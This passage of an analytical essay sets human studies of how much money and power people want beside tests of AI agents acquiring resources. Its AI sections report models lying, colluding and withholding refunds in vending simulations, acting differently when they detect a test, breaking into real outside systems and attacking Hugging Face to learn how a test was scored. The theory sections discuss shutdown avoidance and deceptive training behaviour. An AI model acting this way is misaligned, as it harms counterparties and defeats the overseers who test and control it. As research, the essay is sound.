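The medallists may have written some of their earlier papers partly to gain recognition. Once they had the medal, they could publish less and follow their curiosity. In that case, they valued recognition partly as a means to other ends, and a single prize could supply most of what they needed. They do not seem to have lost interest in ideas, since many took on the extra work of learning a new subject.

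The rest of the decline is harder to explain. Some medallists may have taken more time off, as economists would expect of people who become richer. Others may have had less time for research because they were asked to give lectures and sit on committees. The comparison could also exaggerate the decline. Two of the prizes that Borjas and Doran used to identify contenders, the Abel and the Wolf, are usually awarded late in a career, so mathematicians whose output fell early may have been less likely to be counted as contenders.

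Prizes do not always have this effect. Borjas and Doran cite a study of the John Bates Clark Medal, an award for economists, which found that winners became more productive afterwards. So we can't assume that ambitious researchers generally ease off after winning recognition.

### How much money people say they would want

Few people receive enough money to show where their wants end, so psychologists have used surveys instead. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal" life. The choices ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, the highest of which would have made someone the richest person in the world at the time.

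Fewer than 25% chose $100 billion and most chose $10 million or less, according to the researchers' own account in CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*. The most popular answers were $1 million and $10 million (Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life*). In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough, and in some the figure was as low as $1 million (Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire*).

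Culture seems to explain only some of the variation. Unlimited wants were less common in the United Kingdom, which Bain and Bongiorno describe as individualistic and concerned about equality. But Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that such wants were also rare in China, where people are more collectivist and more accepting of inequality.

Most people didn't choose $100 billion, even though the money was imaginary and nothing stopped them. This is informative because people usually overstate what they want in hypothetical questions, where they don't have to pay for it. However, they may be bad at predicting what would satisfy them.

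Someone might choose less for other reasons, though. Some people may not have wanted to look greedy, even in a survey. Others may have thought that being the richest person in the world would bring kidnappers, lawsuits and begging letters, and might have gladly taken the fortune without those drawbacks.

The survey's wording also matters, because a woman who wanted to eradicate malaria could truthfully say that her own ideal life would cost $1 million, yet find a use for all of the $100 billion. The survey is therefore better evidence of how much people want to spend on their own lives than of how much they could use for all their goals.

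Economists also objected that people want more as they get more, citing research by Richard Easterlin and colleagues that used 16 years of American survey data. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno reply that the earlier analyses used highly selective parts of those data, which cover 11,865 people in full. The dispute matters because someone whose limit keeps rising just ahead of their wealth would behave much like someone with no limit, and a survey that asks each person only once can't distinguish the two.

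Even if the answers are accurate, the limits are high compared with what most people earn. For a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78, $1 million comes to $25,000 a year and $10 million to $250,000. A number theorist who chose $1 million might well have enough on a professor's salary. If she chose $10 million, she would still want much more than most universities pay, and we would need another reason why she did not pursue it, such as the years of mathematics she would have to give up.

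The survey is also compatible with the lottery results. Only about a tenth of the American winners gained more than $200,000, so most of them could have kept spending more and still had far less than the amount people call ideal. Limits to wants may therefore explain why someone with $50 million stops trying to make more, but they don't explain well why most people never get near that amount.

### Paying to stay in charge

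Power is harder to study than money because it usually comes with higher pay, more status and better working conditions. A manager who fights to keep her position may want the power itself or any of these benefits. Experimenters can separate these motives by creating small situations in which someone earns less by staying in control.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, had pairs of people play a game as boss and subordinate. Each pair had to choose one of several projects without knowing at first what each would pay. Both players could spend money on searching to raise their chance of finding out. Whoever had authority made the final choice, and the boss could hand that authority to the subordinate before the search began.

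A boss can profit from handing authority to a subordinate, for example when the subordinate's favourite project is nearly as good for the boss as her own. A subordinate who will choose the project has a strong reason to search hard, so the boss can save the cost of searching and still expect a good result. Yet bosses often kept their authority when they would have earned more by giving it up. People in charge also searched more than was worthwhile, while many subordinates searched too little.

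This doesn't prove that the bosses enjoyed control. They may have doubted that the subordinate would search hard, or disliked the risk of depending on someone else. In a lecture on an early version of the experiment, Fehr (2010) reported that more loss-averse people were more likely to keep authority. They may have seen it as something they already owned and didn't want to lose, even if they wouldn't have paid much to get it.

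In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed an experiment that could rule out some of these explanations. They first found the point at which a boss was indifferent between keeping a decision and handing it over. They then measured how much the same person valued the resulting gambles when no decision was attached.

For example, suppose Maria has a 60% chance of winning $20 if she keeps the decision. She says she will hand it over only if her partner works hard enough to give her at least an 80% chance of $18. Later, the experimenters offer her the same two gambles as plain lottery tickets, and she values the first at $11 and the second at $13. Since she set 80% as her minimum for giving up the decision, she treated the two gambles as equally good when the first also put her in charge. Being in charge must therefore have been worth about $2 to her,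 beyond the money it could bring.

Maria's attitude to risk can't explain the difference, because the chances and payments are the same both times. Her opinion of her partner can't explain it either, because she names the effort she requires and keeps the decision if her partner offers less. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of people valued decision rights beyond their material benefit. They suggest this may help explain why managers value power and why people choose to work for themselves. It would also fit the behavior of the American lottery winners who started businesses that earned very little.

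But a person might enjoy having a decision right for several reasons. It lets Maria influence her partner's earnings, determine her own, and avoid having her partner decide for her. The experiment measures the combined value of all three, so it doesn't show that people like having power over others.

### Power over other people

Pikulina and Tergiman tried to isolate that part in *Preferences for Power* (2020). In their "Power Game", people could accept a lower payment in return for control over another person's payment. In another invented example, a player might choose between $10, with her partner's payment already fixed, and $9 with the right to set her partner's payment. If she takes the $9, she can't recover the dollar by using that right.

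A substantial fraction of people accepted the lower payment. Pikulina and Tergiman report that generosity or spite towards the partner does not explain the results, and nor do mistakes, confusion or a wish to send a signal. People valued the power more when they determined the other person's outcome directly. How much they valued it also depended on how much discretion they had and on the relationship between the two people.

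In *Allures of Power Data*, Moira Gidseg (2026) tries to identify what people enjoy about having power. She distinguishes a person's own awareness of having it, other people's awareness of it, and the range of options it gives. Her experiment adds a "Points Power Game", in which people can pay to control an outcome that makes no material difference to their partner. *Allure of Power* (2025), an earlier version, also aims to measure how often people buy power and then don't use it. People who do that are very unlikely to have wanted power for what it would change.

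In *Who Wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz also found a taste for power outside university laboratories, in samples of the general population in six countries. In their experiment, a participant decided how to divide earnings between two other people, which makes it easier to separate influence over others from the participant's own gain. The strength of the taste varied substantially from person to person.

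That variation could help explain why one able person seeks high office and another avoids it. But so far, the evidence for a taste for power comes mostly from experiments with small payments and brief encounters between people who may never meet again. Someone who gives up a dollar to control a stranger's payment might not give up evenings and weekends for twenty years to run a company.

### Wanting power in order to be independent

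People may also seek power so that nobody has power over them. Social psychologists tested this idea in nine studies in Europe, the United States and India. They distinguished between power as influence over other people and power as autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence. Experiencing power as autonomy predicted a desire for more power, but experiencing it as influence did not. Gaining autonomy reduced people's desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

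This finding fits the number theorist's case well. A professor with a permanent post has hardly any authority over other people, but she can decide what to work on and few people can tell her to stop. If she wanted power for the autonomy it brings, she already has most of that autonomy, and becoming head of department would mean more meetings and less freedom. A junior bank employee who wanted the same autonomy might have to become a senior manager, or rich enough to leave, to get it. The two could therefore acquire very different amounts of power and money while pursuing the same goal.

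The nine studies and the experiments in which people paid for power over others can both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because they measured different things. The nine studies examined what makes people want power in general, and influence may matter little to the average person even if a sizeable minority enjoys it enough to pay a small amount for it. They also relied largely on what people said about their desires. Wanting to be free sounds better than wanting to control people, so some participants may have understated how much they liked influence, perhaps even to themselves.

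### Satiable, instrumental and intrinsic wants

The clearest evidence of satiable goals is what people say about how much money they would need and about wanting less power once they are independent. Lottery winners' behaviour is weaker evidence, because they spent more as well as earning less. Their choices fit better with valuing money as a means to other things, since they exchanged much of it for goods, free time and, in America, probably more pleasant jobs. The medallists similarly seem to have used their standing to work on what interested them.

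Only the experiments that removed the material benefits of control give good evidence of an intrinsic taste for it. Bartling and colleagues show that most people have some taste for making decisions themselves, and Pikulina and Tergiman show that a smaller but substantial group likes deciding what happens to others. I put less weight on the bosses' refusal to delegate, because loss aversion could explain much of it.

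Different motives can lead to the same behaviour for a long time. Suppose three fund managers each work 70 hours a week and have $5 million. One wants to retire with $10 million, one is saving to endow a mathematics institute, and one likes being in charge. An observer could not tell which was which from their wealth and working hours. The difference might appear when the first reaches $10 million and leaves, or when someone offers the other two a billion dollars to give up control of the fund.

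## Resource acquisition by trained AI agents: tests and incidents

Unlike economists studying the number theorist and the fund manager, researchers testing AI agents can give them all the same task, starting money and customers, and then repeat the test. This removes differences in opportunity and averages out most of the luck. But when an agent makes money because it was told to, we learn little about what it would do without the instruction.

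The reason an agent acquired something therefore matters. Acquisition is instructed if someone told the agent to get the resource, task-serving if the agent sought it to help with some other task it had been given, and unprompted if it served no task that anyone had set. For example, a programming agent might rent extra computers because its user asked for them (instructed), because its program was running too slowly (task-serving), or because it wanted to keep them after finishing the work (unprompted). Instrumental convergence predicts task-serving acquisition by agents with many different tasks. Unprompted acquisition would suggest that an agent had goals of its own, but the resource could be either one of those goals or a means to them.

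An agent that realises it is being tested may also behave better than usual, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

### What models say they prefer

Most current AI agents run on language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of human writing. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 23 such models had consistent preferences. Its approach resembles revealed-preference theory, which infers preferences from choices, but it mostly recorded the models' stated preferences.

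The researchers started with 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. In each question, the model had to choose between two outcomes by answering A or B. The researchers repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first, and recorded how often it chose each outcome. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to pick the pairs expected to be most informative.

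Next, they looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts a distance along a standard bell curve into a probability. Suppose x has an average utility of 1.5 and y has 0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If the best fit still predicts the choices badly, the model has no stable ranking.

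Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, had more consistent preferences. The largest models gave circular answers (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x) in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options that Mazeika and colleagues sampled. Random answers would be circular in 25% of them. This test is therefore much harder to pass by accident than the consumer-choice tests described earlier, in which almost any behaviour can look consistent.

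However, a model could pass by ranking outcomes by how cheerful their descriptions sound, and that ranking might not affect what it does. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but this is still only evidence of what they say.

The researchers scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI system, then compared the scores with the models' utilities. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion, and this preference did not vary with capability. More capable models generally disliked coercive power more, although a few of them still favoured it.

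Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be better at noticing their instrumental reasons, so we might expect the preference for power to grow with capability. It didn't, which is mild evidence against his prediction, but the questions gave the models no task for which power would be useful.

In a separate experiment, larger models did seem to value some things as means to an end. Mazeika and colleagues described 20 situations in which two starting points led to a good or bad result with different probabilities. If the good result is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a starting point with a 70% chance of the good result should be worth 0.7. Larger models came closer to this pattern, and the effect disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

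More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text. If so, capable models' preferences may differ less than people's do.

Nobody told these models to acquire anything, so their preference for non-coercive power was unprompted. But the questionnaire gave them nothing to acquire, and they could easily have realised that they were answering one.

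### Tasks that tempt a model to break rules

Scenario tests give the model a task instead of asking for its preferences. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) used one to study reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results it gets. The researchers expected models trained directly this way to pursue instrumental goals more often than models trained on human ratings of their answers, and their early results pointed that way. In some cases, a model told to make money pursued self-replication. This would be task-serving acquisition, since more copies could earn more money.

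The models they compared differed in more than their training, so it is hard to know whether reinforcement learning was responsible. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) addresses the same question with a cleaner comparison, using checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3. Checkpoints are copies saved at different stages of training, so they have the same size and architecture.

The scoring of responses is also a weakness of these tests. In the OLMo-3 study, another language model scores the response to each of 76 tasks from 0 to 1, and a response counts as pursuing an instrumental goal if it scores above 0.5. A model whose responses all scored 0.45 would therefore get a rate of 0%, while one whose responses all scored 0.55 would get 100%. Two judges may also disagree about the same response, so the study measures how often they reach the same verdict. Separately, the tested model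 may recognise that a scenario is artificial and treat it as fiction.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid these problems in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models realistic computer tasks where breaking an instruction could be useful, then checked what the models had actually changed on the machine. They kept the stakes low so that models would be less likely to role-play or suspect a test.

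In 1,680 trials, models rarely broke instructions in this way, but most did so at least once. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases. If all ten models had the same number of trials, those two broke instructions about eight times as often, on average, as the others. Circumstances also mattered, since three tasks accounted for 84.9% of the cases.

The models had the same jobs, so this is fairly good evidence that they differ in what they are willing to do to complete a task. Skill could still explain some of the difference, because a model that looked for a forbidden shortcut and failed to find one might seem obedient, although the researchers also reviewed records of what the models did.

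### The same business, very different sums

*Vending-Bench* (2025) measured acquisition more directly by giving models a simulated vending machine to run. It mainly tested whether they could stay coherent over a long period. Each step was simple, but the models often performed worse over time.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. Andon Labs instructs the agent to treat maximising profits and its bank balance as its primary goal, and tells it that only the final balance counts.

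The table gives six models' average balances as of September 2026 and the conduct that Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports. Some of this conduct occurred in the "Arena", a version of the benchmark in which several models run competing machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
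| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

Andon Labs gives margins of error of about $1,100 for GPT-6 Astra and $2,100 for Claude Opus 5, so the gap of about $4,300 between them is probably real. The gap between Opus 5 and Grok 4.7 may be due to chance. Grok 4.3, an earlier model, finished with $35.

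Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times what GPT-6 Astra made with the best result.

Every AI model received the same instructions, so the instructions explain why all of them pursued money but not why some ended up with more. In the model of time and resources, this is like giving every agent the same high resource share, α, which leaves earning ability as the main source of differences. The AI models might still care about other things that reduce their earnings, such as honesty. If this explained much of the difference in earnings, the dishonest models should generally have earned more, but the top earner never lied. However, the averages can't show what any one model would have earned if it had behaved differently.

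### Skill, settings and suspicion

Andon Labs reports that the most successful models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and find goods at low prices, either by bargaining persistently or by looking for better suppliers. Both depend mostly on skill, though persistence could partly reflect how strongly a model pursues its goal.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier Claude models, but also fixed prices less often and showed none of their deception or power-seeking. This better behavior was probably not the main reason it earned less, because most of its problems were ordinary mistakes. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, agreed to pay about twice as much for goods, and often left its machine mostly empty.

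Andon Labs then reran Opus 4.8 on a setting that made it reason less before acting. It earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning had filled the model's working memory, forcing it to condense its notes and lose details more often. Both settings used the same trained model, much as Stern compared several job offers made to the same biologist, so a difference in goals is unlikely to explain the difference in earnings.

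Claude Fable 5 showed the opposite pattern of conduct and results from GPT-6 Astra. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it was the only model to start price-fixing in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, yet it finished behind both. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could influence the competitor's prices. Nobody had told it to seek power over competitors, so this was task-serving. Fable 5 identified its environment as a simulation, and at one point reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real.

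Models' dispositions clearly affected how they pursued money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. It is less clear that such behaviour had much effect on their earnings.

A model may also earn less because of what it believes about its situation. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. It recognized the test and remembered details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it could not get wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly.

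The model's suspicions were partly correct, since the test includes dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds. If those suspicions made it cautious, it could have earned less than its rivals even if it wanted money as much as they did and was no less skilled in general. But its weak bargaining may have been a separate failing.

*AutoVend* (2026) describes a test in which agents run vending machines at several sites. It argues that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so the test also measures performance on different parts of the work, and how performance changes over time and with the size of the business.

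In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five businesses with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000 and that the models had to make a profit without human help. All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
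| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra kept the most money because it did the least. It sold nothing and spent only $65 per business on advertising, so its final balance alone doesn't show that it was the most skilled at business or the keenest to make money. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent more, and 77 hours may have been too short for a new business to recover its costs.

In all these business tests, the model is told to make as much money as possible, so the results can't show whether it would stop when it had enough. A researcher could instead tell a model to finish the year with $2,000. A model that stopped at $2,500 might be keeping a safety margin, but one that continued to $10,000 would be acquiring far more than its task required. Running this test on models with similar skill would show whether they stop at different points.

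### When models suspect a test

Like Fable 5.2, some other recent models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the developer's report on the new model's abilities and behaviour. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the records from an automated audit, they found signs that the model regarded the situation as a test and let this affect an important choice. The figures for three slightly older Claude models were between 32% and 36%.

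cheema complains that the card says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, provides one measurement. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of trials of a task designed to tempt it. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

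peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from one artificial task. Cheating is also different from acquiring resources. But if the finding holds more widely, a model that leaves money or computing power alone in an obvious test may be less restrained elsewhere.

A system card can also miss a difference between models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. Three months later, the company reported that Mythos 5 had behaved much worse than it had expected from its testing.

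### Agents that gained unauthorised access

That report, an assessment published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercises or tried to hide what they did, so the access served the assigned task. It attributed their behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning about whether their surroundings were real.

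In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during another cybersecurity test. Staff from METR, an independent evaluator, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They knew they were in a test and that the attack was unethical and outside the test's limits.

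These agents also acquired resources for their tasks, though to score well rather than to do the work itself. But some risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help others, which is hard to explain if each agent wanted only to pass. The investigators found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. Nobody had assigned them that goal, so part of the attack may have had an unprompted motive.

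Both cases support the central idea of instrumental convergence. The agents had narrow tasks and no apparent goal of controlling other people's computers for its own sake, yet they sought access as a means of completing those tasks. The incidents don't show how often this happens. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious as its four, although the model presumably had no similar opportunity in most of those records.

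The incidents also provide some evidence on whether equally capable agents behave differently. Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident as an exercise that no model could solve without going outside its limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A lack of skill is unlikely to explain the newer models' lower rate.

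Mythos 5's commitment to the task probably distorted its judgment about whether the system was real. During the incident, it repeatedly said that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the earlier part of the task, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence fairly well, which weakens the explanation that it went further because it was less capable of recognising a real system.

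Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 would stop if it had clearer evidence that the system was real. Somewhat clearer evidence made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. By contrast, Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was a real company, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no permission. The two models seem to differ in what they treat as a reason to stop, although Anthropic gave them clues about different facts.

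Training can change this kind of disposition. Anthropic found that adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning, which may explain some of the newer models' restraint. But whenever the newer models took a harmful action in the recreated incident, they had first said, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% figure may therefore not show what they would do to a real company.

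## What human evidence can and cannot predict about AI agents

Tests of AI agents cover a few tasks and mostly short periods, whereas the human evidence covers whole careers and millions of people. Forecasters have a much stronger case for using the human evidence to predict how AI agents' goals form than for using it to predict how much agents with a given goal will acquire.

### People as examples of learned goals

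Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who study how to make AI systems want what their developers intend, argue that people are the best available evidence of how an intelligent agent comes to care about anything. Researchers had often imagined an agent, such as one that wants the world to contain as many diamonds as possible, and asked how to write down its goal. Turner and Pope point out that some people already care about diamonds. Their genes and experience must have produced this somehow, so an explanation certainly exists, whereas one may not exist for an imaginary agent.

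Genes alone can't explain what people care about. Most people come to love their families, but a genome contains no description of them. Turner thinks evolution supplied fairly crude rewards, from which each person develops particular goals through experience. Similarly, developers reward a model for some answers and not others, and the model ends up with dispositions that nobody wrote down. On this view, training works like an upbringing, and a model's goals depend on which behaviour its developers rewarded and in what situations.

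In the career studies, the goals of some doctoral students and bankers may have changed with experience. If training similarly shapes the goals of AI agents, two equally capable models with different training could acquire very different amounts of resources. A forecaster would then need to know about a model's training as well as its test scores.

Language models may resemble people more than other AI systems do, because they learn from human writing. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that these models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean before developers start to shape their behaviour, so training can build goals out of those concepts. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't aim people directly at spreading their genes, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently. But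 a model can know what honesty means without caring about it, and Carlsmith still thinks current models' motives may turn out to be very strange.

Like LeCun, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, objects to the assumption that every capable problem-solver will resemble an animal. But he adds that models of rational agents are also human-like, because their inventors were idealising people. Someone who uses expected utility to avoid comparing AI agents with people is therefore still relying on that comparison.

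Even if upbringing is the right comparison, nobody knows how to reproduce it in a machine. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes people's innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point, but describes what code would lead to good motives as an unsolved question.

### Restraint that depends on circumstances

The amounts of resources that people acquire are less likely to carry over to AI agents, because much human restraint may come from the conditions people live in. The number theorist has perhaps forty working years, so a decade in finance would take a quarter of the time she has for mathematics. An AI model is a file of numbers (its weights) that lasts as long as someone keeps it. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that in other species death wipes out whatever each generation learned during its life. A saved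 model keeps what it learned in training. But many AI agents run for an hour and keep nothing afterwards, which gives them less reason than a person has to save for the future.

People are also roughly equal in strength. Some critics of Turner and Pope think this explains much of human decency, since people often mistreat animals, which are far weaker. But parents have enormous power over small children and mostly love them, and some people give up meat for the sake of animals they will never meet, so equal strength can't be the only source of restraint. In Tarsney's analysis, instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with near-absolute power. Nobody has ever come close to having that much power, so we don't know how well the other sources of restraint would hold, and studies of careers can't be used to find out.

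A fund manager who steals from clients may lose his licence, his friends and his liberty. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, observe that the norms and institutions that constrain people don't constrain AI systems. A court can't send a model to prison. But its developers can read everything it writes, retrain it or delete it, which no employer can do to a member of staff. AI agents may therefore face tighter control than people while they stay on their developers' computers, and much looser control if they escape.

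Competition makes money hard to acquire, and AI agents could face less or more of it than people do. An agent far more capable than its competitors would find many opportunities that nobody else could take. If a hundred companies ran similar agents, each agent would face as much competition as able graduates do in finance.

Finally, people tend to run out of things they want to buy for themselves, at least at the $10 million or so that many named in the survey on ideal lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, expect it to have no such limit. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that a superintelligence might care about anything from a hundred to ten million strange things. If even one of those wants had no limit, the agent could always use more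 resources, however easily it satisfied the rest.

That reasoning is sound for an agent that cares about long-term outcomes and has easy ways to pursue them. Carlsmith thinks developers should avoid building agents with such aims, and would prefer agents that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, much as an honest person doesn't calculate the consequences before refusing to steal. Such an agent could have quite alien motives and still be safe, provided it rejects every dangerous opportunity it actually meets. He concedes that an agent with some long-term aims might look for a way to gain power that its scruples don't rule out.

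### Reasoning from goals or acting from habit

In the online dispute over Amodei's essay, his defender described a programming agent that knows taking over the world might raise its chance of finishing a piece of software. The agent just writes the software, because training shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code will exist. If trained habits dominate, agents will pursue resources only where their training has encouraged it.

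People sometimes reason backwards from a goal, as engineers had to do to put anyone on the Moon. But experts in many fields see the right move at once, while novices have to work it out, and most people decide how to live largely by doing what others do.

In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen describes once hoping that AI could remain useful without goals, because current language models seemed useful without them. Gillen now thinks this hope was mistaken for future models that can do research, because a system can overcome new obstacles only if it chooses actions for their consequences.

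This is a good argument that very capable agents will do some reasoning from ends to means, but it doesn't show how widely they will search for means. An agent can work around a broken program without considering whether to buy the data centre. In the 2026 break-ins, AI agents searched more widely than their developers wanted, though further training may have made newer models more restrained.

Amodei's critic replied that even if one developer builds a capable agent with no interest in power, another can build a stronger one that seeks it. This argument doesn't depend on how any particular agent thinks. Suppose 100 agents start with one unit of resources each. Ninety-five never add to it, and five double their holdings every year. After ten years, the five have 5,120 of the 5,215 units, or 98%, even though the typical agent has acquired nothing.

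The example assumes that nobody interferes for ten years. In practice, developers and customers choose which AI agents run, and a company that needs a bookkeeping agent has no reason to pick one that rents servers for its own purposes. Competition for customers favours agents that acquire resources for their owners, and will favour those that acquire resources for themselves only if owners can't tell the difference or don't check.

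### A theorem about trained agents

The original theorem about counting options covered every possible goal, although developers don't choose goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered only goals for which an agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. More than one goal usually fits. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. Its behaviour fitted both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

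Suppose a trained agent meets a situation unlike anything in its training, and can either shut down or carry on. We can alter any goal that fits the training and makes shutting down the best choice by swapping the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for another new state that the agent can reach and keep revisiting. The altered goal still fits the training, because neither state occurred there. But it makes carrying on the better choice, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly, whereas it can shut down only once.

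If the agent can revisit *n* states in this way, each goal that favours shutting down has *n* counterparts that favour avoiding shutdown. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is half if *n* is 1, 90% if it is 9 and 99% if it is 99.

The agent must also care enough about the future. Suppose the agent needs ten more steps to reach the other state than to shut down, and can then stay there. An agent that values each step 10% less than the one before would not shut down after the swap, but one that values each step 20% less still might.

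Krakovna and Kramar's result is sensitive to several of the simplifying assumptions they list. They assume that rewards are never negative. If every state carried a penalty instead, an agent would lose reward with each step and would often do best to shut down. They also assume that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Real agents are rarely cut off so completely, and what they learned about familiar states might make shutdown more or less attractive. Like the original theorem, this one doesn't show that agents would accumulate resources.

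The proof also doesn't settle the dispute over habits. It relies on a property that *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* calls retargetability, which roughly means that swapping rewards around can redirect an agent's choices. An agent can have this property without being perfectly rational, so one that runs largely on trained habits might have it too. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and Amodei's defender might dispute that assumption.

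The most doubtful assumption is that training picks at random among the goals that fit the training data. Thorstad discusses a simple agent that learned to collect keys when its developers wanted it to open chests. He thinks a system trained on text about nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This response is stronger evidence of what the model understands than of what it would do.

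Training could also favour goals that lead to power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a model with power-seeking goals that predicts its supervisors will penalise bad behaviour. It would behave well during training and earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goals that led it to seek those rewards. Once it detected that training had ended, it would pursue power more directly.

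Developers can try to influence which goal an agent has. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* proposes rewarding agents for choosing at random between shorter and longer runs, and for doing as well as possible within whichever they choose. If this training generalized to new situations, the agents would have no preference about how long they ran. The theorem doesn't show whether it would generalize, because it assumes that training is no guide to how an agent values states it has never visited.

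### Changing the model of time and resources

In the earlier model, an agent with no wealth and an earning ability of 100 acquires 10 if its resource share, α, is 0.1, and 60 if α is 0.6. It stops there because acquiring more would take more of its own time. AI agents may differ from people in ways that change this. The numbers below are again only illustrations.

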